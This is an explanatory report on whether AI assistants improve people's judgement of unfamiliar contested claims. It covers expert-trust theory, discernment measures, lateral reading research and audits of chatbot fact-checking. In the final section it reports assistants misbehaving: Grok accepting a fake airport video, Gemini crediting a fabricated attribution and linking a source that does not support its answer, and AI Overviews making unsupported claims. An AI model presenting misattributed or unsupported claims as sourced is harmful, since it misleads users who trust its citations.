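# Do AI assistants help or harm people's judgement of unfamiliar contested claims?

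## What does it mean to evaluate an unfamiliar contested claim well?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok whether disputed statements are true, including statements about a medical treatment, the effect of a tax, or something a politician did. The assistants often search the web before answering. An unfamiliar contested claim is a factual claim that sources disagree about and that the reader lacks the background knowledge to settle alone. Psychologists, computer scientists and communication researchers now run experiments on whether assistants leave people better or worse at judging such claims. The problem of how a layperson should decide whom to believe is much older than AI assistants.

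Suppose a reader sees a video that mentions a laboratory study and claims that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. An oncologist would quickly dismiss the claim, but the reader does not know whether an effect on cells in a dish means anything for a patient, and so asks an assistant. The assistant replies with a fluent paragraph that may or may not be right. The communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar used this claim in an experiment with 477 people, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant sent one prompt to a supposed new health assistant, received false information, and rated its credibility. Participants who got a highly conversational reply found the information more credible than those who got a plainer one.

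About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which is based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Of all adults, 42% use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 24% reported using chatbots to fact-check something they had seen online or heard from someone, in a March survey of 1,000 American adults about informing themselves on politics. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and a third of those users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is.

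Nearly all Americans who consult chatbots about health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). But a wrong answer can feel as helpful as a right one. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of those who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to determine what is true.

### The layperson's problem

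Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard form, in which two people who both appear to be experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. Unlike a scientist judging another scientist, the novice has no views of the subject firm enough to use and cannot retrain in time, so the novice has to judge the people instead. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is.

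For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might serve this purpose: the arguments the two sides offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. An assistant could supply some evidence of each kind, but its value varies considerably from one kind to another.

Arguments are the least promising, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice has no way to tell whether it is true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and concedes that a well-coached witness can fake some of its signs. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a prepared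 debater to outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert also debates well. An assistant can lay out more of both sides' arguments in a minute than most readers would ever find for themselves. But because the assistant writes them, the polish of a rebuttal reflects the assistant's prose and is little evidence of the expert's command of the subject. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out more generally that people who are fluent in the language of a field tend to know the field, because people usually pick up the two together, whereas a chatbot produces the expert style whether or not the content is right.

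Agreement looks better, since an assistant can report what most specialists think. But agreement counts only so far as the experts are independent of each other, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. X's belief should move the novice by the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Suppose an expert, X, would believe a claim, H, with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The ratio is 2, so a novice who began at even odds should go to 67% on learning that X believes H. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds by another ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if H is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if H is false. If Y is independent of X and equally reliable, this doubles the odds again, which takes the novice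 to 80%. If Y repeats whatever X thinks, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 67%. The same is true for any number of experts who follow X only some of the time, provided each is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

It matters where a claim first came from and who passed it on to the reader. If an assistant cites eight pages that all copied the same press release, they amount to one piece of evidence. Asking a second assistant helps only if it would catch the first one's mistake, which is doubtful when both draw on much the same web pages.

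Credentials and interests are easier to look up and understand. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who can't interpret the trials can still take the sponsor into account. Readers who practise lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about its author, mostly collect this sort of evidence.

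Goldman puts most hope in track records. Novices can check some of an expert's past claims, even if they couldn't have judged them at the time, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain at another. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An expert who is repeatedly right about things that only later become obvious has shown some special way of knowing them, and a novice can verify this without having that ability. An assistant could find old forecasts and compare them with events.

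The assistant is also a putative expert, so the reader has to decide whether to trust it, as with any other. Magnus doubts that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk and no separate model of the world. This argument applies better to a system that answers from memory than to one that searches for documents and quotes them. Goldman's test also doesn't depend on what goes on inside an expert. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a system need not understand truth to deserve some trust, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. But Magnus's practical worry remains. Companies alter their chatbots between one conversation and the next, and accuracy varies with the topic and wording of the question, so a good record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to another. Users also judge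 an assistant's record mostly by questions whose answers they can check, and they can seldom check contested claims.

Levy objects to the whole approach. To judge whether a consensus is independent enough to count, a person has to know how much scientists in that field should defer to one another. Scientists defer a great deal. A biologist, for example, relies on evolutionary theory without having tested it. The right amount of deference differs between fields, and only someone with expertise in a field can tell when it has become excessive, so a novice cannot tell whether a climate dissenter who alleges groupthink is right. Levy grants that Goldman's criteria are sound and that people use them, but thinks they only extend trust from sources a person already trusts to new ones, so they don't help those who begin by trusting the wrong people.

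The objection applies most strongly to arguments and agreement. Seeing that a company paid for a trial takes much less expertise, although judging how far the money biased the result again requires a specialist. If Levy is even partly right, the assistant's own reliability matters more than it would on Goldman's account, because many readers will rely on the assistant to decide which other sources to trust. Goldman's own conclusion was mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". A novice who evaluates a claim well may remain uncertain, with confidence that matches what they could learn about the sources.

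### What the studies measure

No single number captures all of this, and researchers have measured at least six different things.

| Outcome | Definition | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | How close a person's beliefs are to the truth | Share of claims judged correctly, or movement of belief towards the right answer |
| Discernment | How well a person separates true claims from false ones | d′ (explained below), or belief in true claims minus belief in false ones |
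| Calibration | The match between how confident a person is and how often the person is right | Stated confidence against the share of correct answers at that level |
| Overreliance | Accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong | Share of the assistant's wrong answers that users adopt |
| Unassisted accuracy | How often a person judges new claims correctly without the assistant | A later test on new claims, with the assistant gone |
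| Quality of the search | What evidence the person looked at before deciding | Sources opened, tracing of provenance, the point at which the person stopped |

People who are rarely very confident can still be poorly calibrated. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, but 45% of those answers were wrong. Well-calibrated people would get at most 10% of such answers wrong.

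Overreliance can't be measured just by how often users agree with the assistant, because some would have given the same answer anyway. Researchers therefore often record users' answers both before and after they see the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures based on this comparison. The "switch fraction" is how often people drop their first answer for the assistant's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards the assistant's answer on a continuous scale. Neither measure separates good changes from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. It also counts rejecting correct advice, or under-reliance, as a failure.

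*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) addresses this with two ratios, both limited to cases where the user and the system at first disagreed. The first is how often the user switched when the user was wrong and the system was right. The second is how often the user held firm when the user was right and the system was wrong. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 40 true-or-false claims. The assistant is right on 30, and the user switches on 24 of those. The user is right on the other 10 and holds firm on 4. Overall, the user switches on 30 of the 40 claims, or 75%, which could reflect either shrewdness or gullibility. The two ratios, 0.8 and 0.4, show that the user usually accepts good advice but resists bad advice less than half the time.

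The quality of the search is the outcome closest to Goldman's concerns, and it can be poor even when the other outcomes look good. A search typically fails through premature convergence, which means settling on a conclusion before looking at available evidence that would have changed it. Someone who asks about ginger, reads one correct sentence and closes the window has an accurate belief but has seen almost no evidence. If the sentence had been wrong, the same behaviour would have left them with a false belief.

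One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Help that raises people's accuracy while they have it may leave them with less practice for when they don't. In an MIT Media Lab study of 67 people, which Cramer describes in *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, participants were 21% more accurate at finding fake news with a chatbot's help, but less capable on their own by the end of four weeks. An assistant that is right more often can also raise people's confidence faster than their accuracy, which makes their calibration worse even though their beliefs are more accurate.

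### Scepticism and discernment

Discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, is the outcome that readers of this research most easily misunderstand. Psychologists use signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, to distinguish it from general scepticism. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* sets out the four possible results: calling a true claim true is a hit, calling a false claim true is a false alarm, calling a true claim false is a miss, and calling a false claim false is a correct rejection. People can make many false alarms because they cannot tell true from false or because they accept nearly every claim. In the second case, their hit rate is also high.

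The standard measure of discernment is d′ ("d-prime"), which is the z-score of the hit rate (the share of true claims a person accepts) minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate (the share of false claims they accept). A z-score here converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person accepts true and false claims at the same rate.

Suppose a reader judges 100 true and 100 false claims, and accepts 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. The z-scores are 0.52 and −0.25, so d′ is about 0.78. The reader then gets sceptical advice (sources lie, be on your guard) and judges a similar set, accepting 55 true claims and 25 false ones. The advice would look successful in a study that tested only false claims, but belief has dropped by 15 points for true and false claims alike. The z-scores are now 0.13 and −0.67, so d′ is about 0.80, and overall accuracy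 is still 65%.

The change was in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject claims whether or not they are true. Its usual measure, c, is minus the average of the two z-scores. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* explains that a negative c means a tendency to answer "true" and a positive c a tendency to answer "false". In the example, c rises from −0.14 to 0.27, so the reader has become more sceptical but hardly better at telling true claims from false ones.

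Whether that is a gain depends on the share of true claims among those the reader sees next. If 80 of the next 100 claims are false, the advice raises the number of correct judgements from 62 to 71. If 80 are true, it lowers the number from 68 to 59. Experiments that use equal numbers of true and false claims don't reveal this difference, and few people know what proportion of the claims they read are true.

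Real interventions show the same pattern. The online game *Bad News* teaches misinformation techniques by having players practise them. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham of all the available data, which found that in all but two cases the game made people readier to call news false without improving their ability to tell true from false. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found the reverse. Hurried participants' accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% because they were worse at telling true from false, with no general drift towards belief or disbelief. The ginger experiment cannot separate the two effects because its assistant gave only false information, so lower credibility ratings in one group could reflect either better judgement or plain distrust.

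### When a fallible assistant helps

An assistant that is sometimes wrong can still make its users more accurate on average. Let p be the share of claims on which the assistant is right, a the user's accuracy on those claims, and b the user's accuracy on the claims it gets wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose, for illustration, that the user is right 92% of the time when the assistant is right (a = 0.92), 35% of the time when it is wrong (b = 0.35), and 65% of the time without help, as in the example above. The assistant then helps on average if its own accuracy, p, exceeds (0.65 − 0.35) / (0.92 − 0.35), or about 0.53, which is a low bar. An assistant that is right 90% of the time raises this user's accuracy from 65% to about 86%.

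The average doesn't show the loss on claims the assistant gets wrong. Out of 1,000 claims, such an assistant is wrong on 100. The user would have judged 65 of those correctly alone, but judges only 35 correctly with the assistant. The 30 additional errors fall where the user most needed independent judgement. When the assistant is wrong on a true-or-false question, the user can be right only by rejecting its answer, so the rate of overreliance is 1 − b, here 65%.

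Someone who copied the assistant every time would score p. When p is above about 0.81, copying would be more accurate than this user's own mix of accepting and overriding answers. With the assistant just described, copying would score 90%, compared with the user's 86%. But copying would also mean 100% overreliance, so researchers measuring accuracy and researchers measuring overreliance could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same person.

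For simplicity, the formula assumes that unaided accuracy is the same on the claims the assistant gets right and the claims it gets wrong. If the assistant fails mainly on claims that people also find hard, and they would get only 45% of those right unaided, its errors lower accuracy on those claims by 10 points instead of 30. If it fails on claims that people usually get right, say 80% of the time, the drop is 45 points. The value of p also depends on the kind of claim. The marketing researcher Cameron Martel, whom Glauser (2026) interviewed for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, thinks AI is very helpful against myths that others have already debunked, but troubling as a guide to unfolding events. The ginger claim is in the first group. Finally, b may fall as p rises, because people who seldom meet an error have little reason to look for one.

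### Compared with what?

The 0.65 in the example stands for a person with no help, and few people with a browser are in that position. If an ordinary web search would bring the same user to 0.75, the assistant must be right about 70% of the time before it is the better choice. If a human fact-check were available and brought the user to 0.90, the assistant would have to be right about 96% of the time.

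The choice of comparison changes real findings too. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check claims, and compared explanations from a language model of that time with a search engine. People who read the explanations were about as accurate as those who searched, so the benefit over searching was speed, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Models have improved greatly since, which raises p, but we can't infer from that alone what happens to b.

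Human fact-checks set a high standard where they exist. Glauser describes an experiment by Martel with more than 14,000 Americans, in which fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% relative to a control group. Because the labels were on the false headlines, they could lower belief in those without causing the blanket distrust that sceptical advice produces. Most claims readers see have no such label, and new ones may not have been fact-checked.

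What people would do without an AI assistant depends on the claim. In a Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of American adults said they turn first to their preferred news organisation for a breaking news event, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. To improve people's judgement, an assistant that replaces a good newspaper has to be better than one that replaces a social media feed. After hearing a stray remark about ginger, people may be most likely to look nothing up.

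## How do fact-checkers judge unfamiliar claims, and can others learn it?

Some people are far better than others at looking up claims. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 45 people judge live websites on social and political issues. Ten were professional fact-checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, ten were historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 were first-year undergraduates at Stanford University. Both comparison groups were strong, since the historians evaluate sources for a living and Stanford had rejected 95% of its applicants the year before.

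Participants thought aloud as they worked and could leave a page or search the web at any time. Each task had a time limit of five to ten minutes. The researchers recorded the screens and scored each person's conclusions against a rubric. They ran six tasks and reported three in detail.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

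Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that Danish-style wages would bring Americans higher food prices and fewer jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization". Both that site and the institute's are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, but neither site discloses this. Participants who had not found the institute after five minutes got a hint and up to three minutes more.

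The last task began with a printed news story about *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit in which nine school students challenged the state's rules on teacher tenure. Participants had to find out who paid the students' legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the campaign group Students Matter.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
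|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatricians: score for judging the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Paediatricians: score for judging the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Paediatricians: time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s (2 of 10 never left) | 100 s (9 of 25 never left) |
| Minimum wage: score before any hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: share who found the PR firm, and time taken | 100%, 3 min 25 s | 60%, 6 min | 40%, 6 min 59 s |
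| Lawsuit: score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to name Welch | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Fact-checkers were faster and more accurate on the first two tasks. On the lawsuit task they were the slowest, but they scored higher because their evidence was better. The rubric gave full marks only to people who had confirmed Welch's role in two sources, at least one of them reputable. Fifteen of the 25 students either never found Welch or relied entirely on questionable sites.

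### Leaving the page

Most historians and students read vertically, meaning they stayed on the page and judged it by its content and appearance. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references at the foot of the College's article, and several took them as a sign that the article was trustworthy. Four of the ten references were to an online dictionary, two news blogs and an advocacy group. Students praised the layout, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements. A website's owner controls all of these features, so they are poor evidence of who the owner is.

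Fact-checkers read laterally, which means they leave an unfamiliar page to see what other sources say about it. One of them, Checker A in the study, looked at an article about the minimum wage for six seconds and clicked on "About", which named the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, found its description of itself "profoundly not helpful", and searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which called the institute one of several front groups for a PR firm. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of it. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm the quotation. She returned to the original page after a little over two minutes.

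Returning to the original page is useful because what people learn elsewhere changes how they read it. Another fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before looking the organisation up. When he returned to the bullying article, he noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and recognised it as an argument against programmes that protect gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

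When researching the lawsuit, fact-checkers also showed what Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, reading through the search results before opening any. One spent nearly 20 seconds reading addresses and snippets, then passed over the sites of groups involved in the case and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. A student who found Welch's name 16 seconds sooner took it from a partisan site set up by a teachers' union and never commented on whose site it was. His answer was right, but he would have accepted a wrong one from that site just as readily.

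Tracing a claim to its origin means following citations back until they stop. Wineburg and McGrew give the example of a Virginia school textbook that claimed thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, some of them under Stonewall Jackson. When the *Washington Post* asked the author for her sources in 2010, she said she had done her research on the internet. Her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honours Confederate soldiers. The only Confederate document about drafting Black soldiers dates from seventeen days before Lee's surrender, nearly two years after Jackson's death. A pupil could have read the textbook page closely without discovering any of this.

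Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, turned these habits into a classroom routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related set of Caulfield's "moves" and the techniques that go with them. For example, students add "Wikipedia" to a search for an unfamiliar source, or run a reverse image search to find where a photograph first appeared.

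The fact-checker study is a limited guide to judging claims. Its rubrics mostly rewarded finding out who was behind a website or a lawsuit, which is close to fact-checkers' daily work. Participants didn't have to decide whether higher wages would raise food prices, and a lobbying firm can be right about that. Knowing the sponsor helps a reader decide how much weight to give the article, but judging the claim itself takes better evidence. The groups were also small, and two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did.

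Lateral reading also requires some prior knowledge. Checker A had to know that a *New York Times* reporter is a more reliable source than an "About" page, and a reader who distrusts newspapers would have been stuck there. Levy's objection to Goldman therefore applies here too.

### Three reports or one

Goldman's point about independent experts applies to news reports too. Suppose a reader gives a claim a one-in-five chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A search turns up three news reports that support it. Suppose each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as it would be if the claim were false. If the three reporters worked independently, the reader should multiply the odds by 3 three times:

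(1/4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, which is a probability of 87%.

If all three copied the same press release, the reader should multiply only once:

(1/4) × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

The reader should think the claim is probably true in one case and probably false in the other, although the search results could look the same in both. If one reporter worked independently and the other two shared a press release, the probability that the claim is true is 69%. If the press release would have gone out whether or not the claim was true, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

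Fact-checkers are wary of a page of search results that all agree, because low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories and the apparent confirmations can have a single origin. Tracing three matching reports to their sources takes a few minutes and can change the verdict more than finding a fourth report.

### Teaching the method

The largest classroom trial of this kind of teaching in American schools took place in Lincoln, Nebraska. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course, and compared 271 students in these classes with 228 in ordinary ones. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021; final version in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, 2022) reports that students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. In Civil Beat's *Fact Checking 101* (2025),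 the researchers describe the improvement as a near doubling.

In a sample lesson, the teacher reads two sources vertically, and the class then investigates them laterally. One is the Against Malaria Foundation's website, which looks plain and asks for money, but independent evaluators rate the charity highly. The other is a post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, whom American regulators had warned three times about illegal health claims. The students learn that a source can deserve more or less trust than its appearance suggests.

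The test was less balanced, because four of its six tasks gave students a source that warranted caution, such as a climate website with fossil-fuel sponsors, according to the supplement by Wineburg and colleagues. In the other two, students picked the better of two sources. Some of the gain could therefore have come from students becoming more suspicious in general. The researchers also randomly assigned whole schools, and Education Week (2020) counted only six, so one unusual school could have affected the result.

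College students can learn the method too. Brodsky and colleagues compared 136 students who took a lateral reading course with 94 who had the usual civics teaching from the same four instructors. Afterwards, students who took the course were more likely to read laterally and to judge sources correctly. Caulfield co-wrote the paper. The final test came only about two weeks after the last lessons.

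Teaching seems to change how people check claims more reliably than it changes what they conclude. In *Measuring what matters*, the share of 109 answers by ninth-graders that showed an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% before five lessons to 61% afterwards. But some of these students looked up a group that denies human-caused climate change, found that it received money from companies such as Exxon Mobil, and wrongly concluded from this that it was credible. The study had no control group, because its purpose was to test the assessment questions.

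Leaving the page to consult other sources is fairly clearly the useful part of fact-checkers' method. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* describes a preregistered online experiment with 1,336 people that compared several kinds of advice. Participants who learned vertical reading, which means looking for warning signs within the content such as odd formatting, became more sceptical of true and false news alike. Those who learned lateral reading, which means consulting outside sources, believed more of the true news and less of the false.

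Teaching people to assess sources has a moderate effect on average. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on such teaching and found an overall effect of g = 0.42, meaning that taught groups scored an average of 0.42 standard deviations higher than untaught groups. The average person who had the teaching would score higher than about 66% of those who did not. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared, and programmes that used the open internet did better than those that did not.

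The results varied widely around that average. Fendt and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval of −0.33 to 1.17, so the effect in another study of this kind would probably fall within that range. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one programme in seven would have no effect or make people's judgement worse. A school that adopts one of these courses therefore can't assume it will get the average benefit. The advantage of lateral reading is also uncertain, because the experiments differed in their participants and tests as well as in what they taught.

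Adults outside a classroom seem to gain less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned a lateral reading strategy for judging news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about specific claims. Both groups' discernment improved slightly, though not all of the effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. After two weeks, neither group differed detectably from the controls.

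People had not necessarily forgotten what they had learned. Discernment had risen in all the groups by the second test, including the control group, perhaps because the first test had made everyone more careful. A lasting benefit could also have been too small for the trial to detect. Still, the German sample is the closest of these to the general public, and its result is the weakest. Students in Nebraska had six hours of lessons with a teacher, who could correct them when they misread what they found.

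### When searching backfires

Simply telling people to "look it up" can do harm. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. The researchers collected popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had a panel of professional fact-checkers rate each one. They then asked members of the public to judge the same articles, and encouraged or required some participants to search online first.

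Searching raised belief in false articles every time, and often raised belief in true ones too. The table shows these effects in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two effects, which is a rough measure of the change in discernment.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers against non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
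| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, some months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Searchers against non-searchers, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not statistically significant. The consistent effect of searching is a general shift towards belief, the opposite of the effect of sceptical advice. Discernment appears to have fallen in the three experiments where people gave a verdict before searching, and risen slightly in the two where they searched first. Whether searching does more harm than good depends on how many of the articles people look up are false. The threshold is about 58% on the figures from experiment 5 and about 23% on those from experiment 2.

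The second experiment also shows that searching can lead people to abandon a correct judgement. After searching, 17.6% of those who had rightly called an article false changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

Aslett and colleagues trace the problem to data voids, topics or search terms for which a search engine can find little reliable material. False stories often cover events that no mainstream outlet has reported, and most are never fact-checked. In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the Google results each person saw. Among people searching about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. Belief was substantially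 higher when unreliable sites made up at least a tenth of the results.

The words people type affect which results they get. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, against 21% of other searches. Part of the gap came from searches that returned the original article, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story warned of an "engineered famine". None of the searches with "famine" alone returned an unreliable site, whereas 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so anyone who typed it mostly found pages by people who already believed the story. An assistant that searches with the user's wording could return the same pages.

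One of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study had the same difficulty when she tried to read laterally. She searched for "minimum wage.com" and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Fact-checkers typically search for the organisation behind a claim and add terms that its critics or a reporter would use. Aslett and colleagues tested searching with little guidance, so their results are evidence against only telling people to search, but they don't show that lateral reading fails.

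The evidence for why searching raised belief is weaker than the evidence that it did. People chose their own search terms, and those already inclined to believe a story may have used its wording for that reason. The central result is also somewhat uncertain, because the professional fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When the researchers kept only articles whose rating would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments.

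Other studies found mixed effects from searching online. In *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023), 96% of participants correctly judged the false items false before searching and 80% did so afterwards, though the paper's statistical test found no reliable change (p = 0.79). Searching did help them recognise true news. By contrast, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, which may have led them to search for criticism.

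*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply. It reanalysed 765 searches about misleading articles from the fifth experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who recognised an article as false had made more searches (1.82 on average, against 1.53), borrowed fewer words from the headline, and seen results from better sources. Later searches in a session also tended to return better sources than earlier ones.

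Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to teach these habits with a single tip on the search page. They gave 200 Americans a fresh misleading article each and advised some of them either to use their own words, to make several searches, or to read all the results before composing a query. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sources people found. Among those told to read all the results, which is close to click restraint, 78% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those given no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers had not planned to test that difference. People told to use their own words did slightly worse than those given no tip, at 55%. The researchers suspect that many participants were confident in their ability to spot false news and ignored the advice.

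## How accurate are assistants' verdicts and citations?

An assistant with web search takes over the steps that many people in the search experiments did badly. The language model first decides whether to search. If it searches, it turns the user's question into one or more queries, and a search engine returns pages or extracts from them. The software adds these texts to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links attached to some of the sentences. Each step can fail, and a failure can undermine the steps after it.

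An assistant's search query can repeat a claim's framing. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed the monastery and the assistant searches in the same words, it may well find the outlets that spread the falsehood, as happened when people in Aslett and colleagues' study searched for "engineered famine". But an assistant can also send several queries and read the results in many languages. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, gives the example of a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish-language source had debunked. An AI tool found the source and summarised it for him.

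Retrieval fails when little reliable material exists yet. During the first days of the Israel–Iran war in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok, X's built-in assistant, about the video 353 times and got 312 answers. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), 31% of Grok's early answers accepted the claim that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. The answers improved after X displayed a Community Note, a correction that volunteers write and rate. Grok cited the note 67 times.

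An assistant can pass on a human correction within a minute, but someone has to write it first, and fewer people may now be doing so. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, users requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than the earlier trend predicted, according to a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou described in Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

Assistants once avoided some of these errors by declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, which found that chatbots spread false information twice as often as they had a year earlier. During that year, companies gave their chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but exposed them to more bad sources on others.

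Finally, an assistant's answer may not match the pages it cites. NPR describes a Washington University in St. Louis study of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. The cited sources did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. A few of these were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

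*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes a worse case. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini credited Radio France with a quotation from a satirical programme. It linked to a video from a British newspaper, the *Telegraph*, that contained none of the information in the answer. A reader who saw only the name and the link would have had good reason to trust both.

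### What the links are worth

Many verdicts come without a source that readers can trace. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which people on X asked Grok to check something. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to reports or searches too vaguely for readers to trace them, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

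Some of the links that assistants give lead to AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-generated text. It classed about 16% of the sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. The figure depends on the detector. An AI-generated page can be correct, but it may only repeat what other pages have already published, and the reader may have no author to look up.

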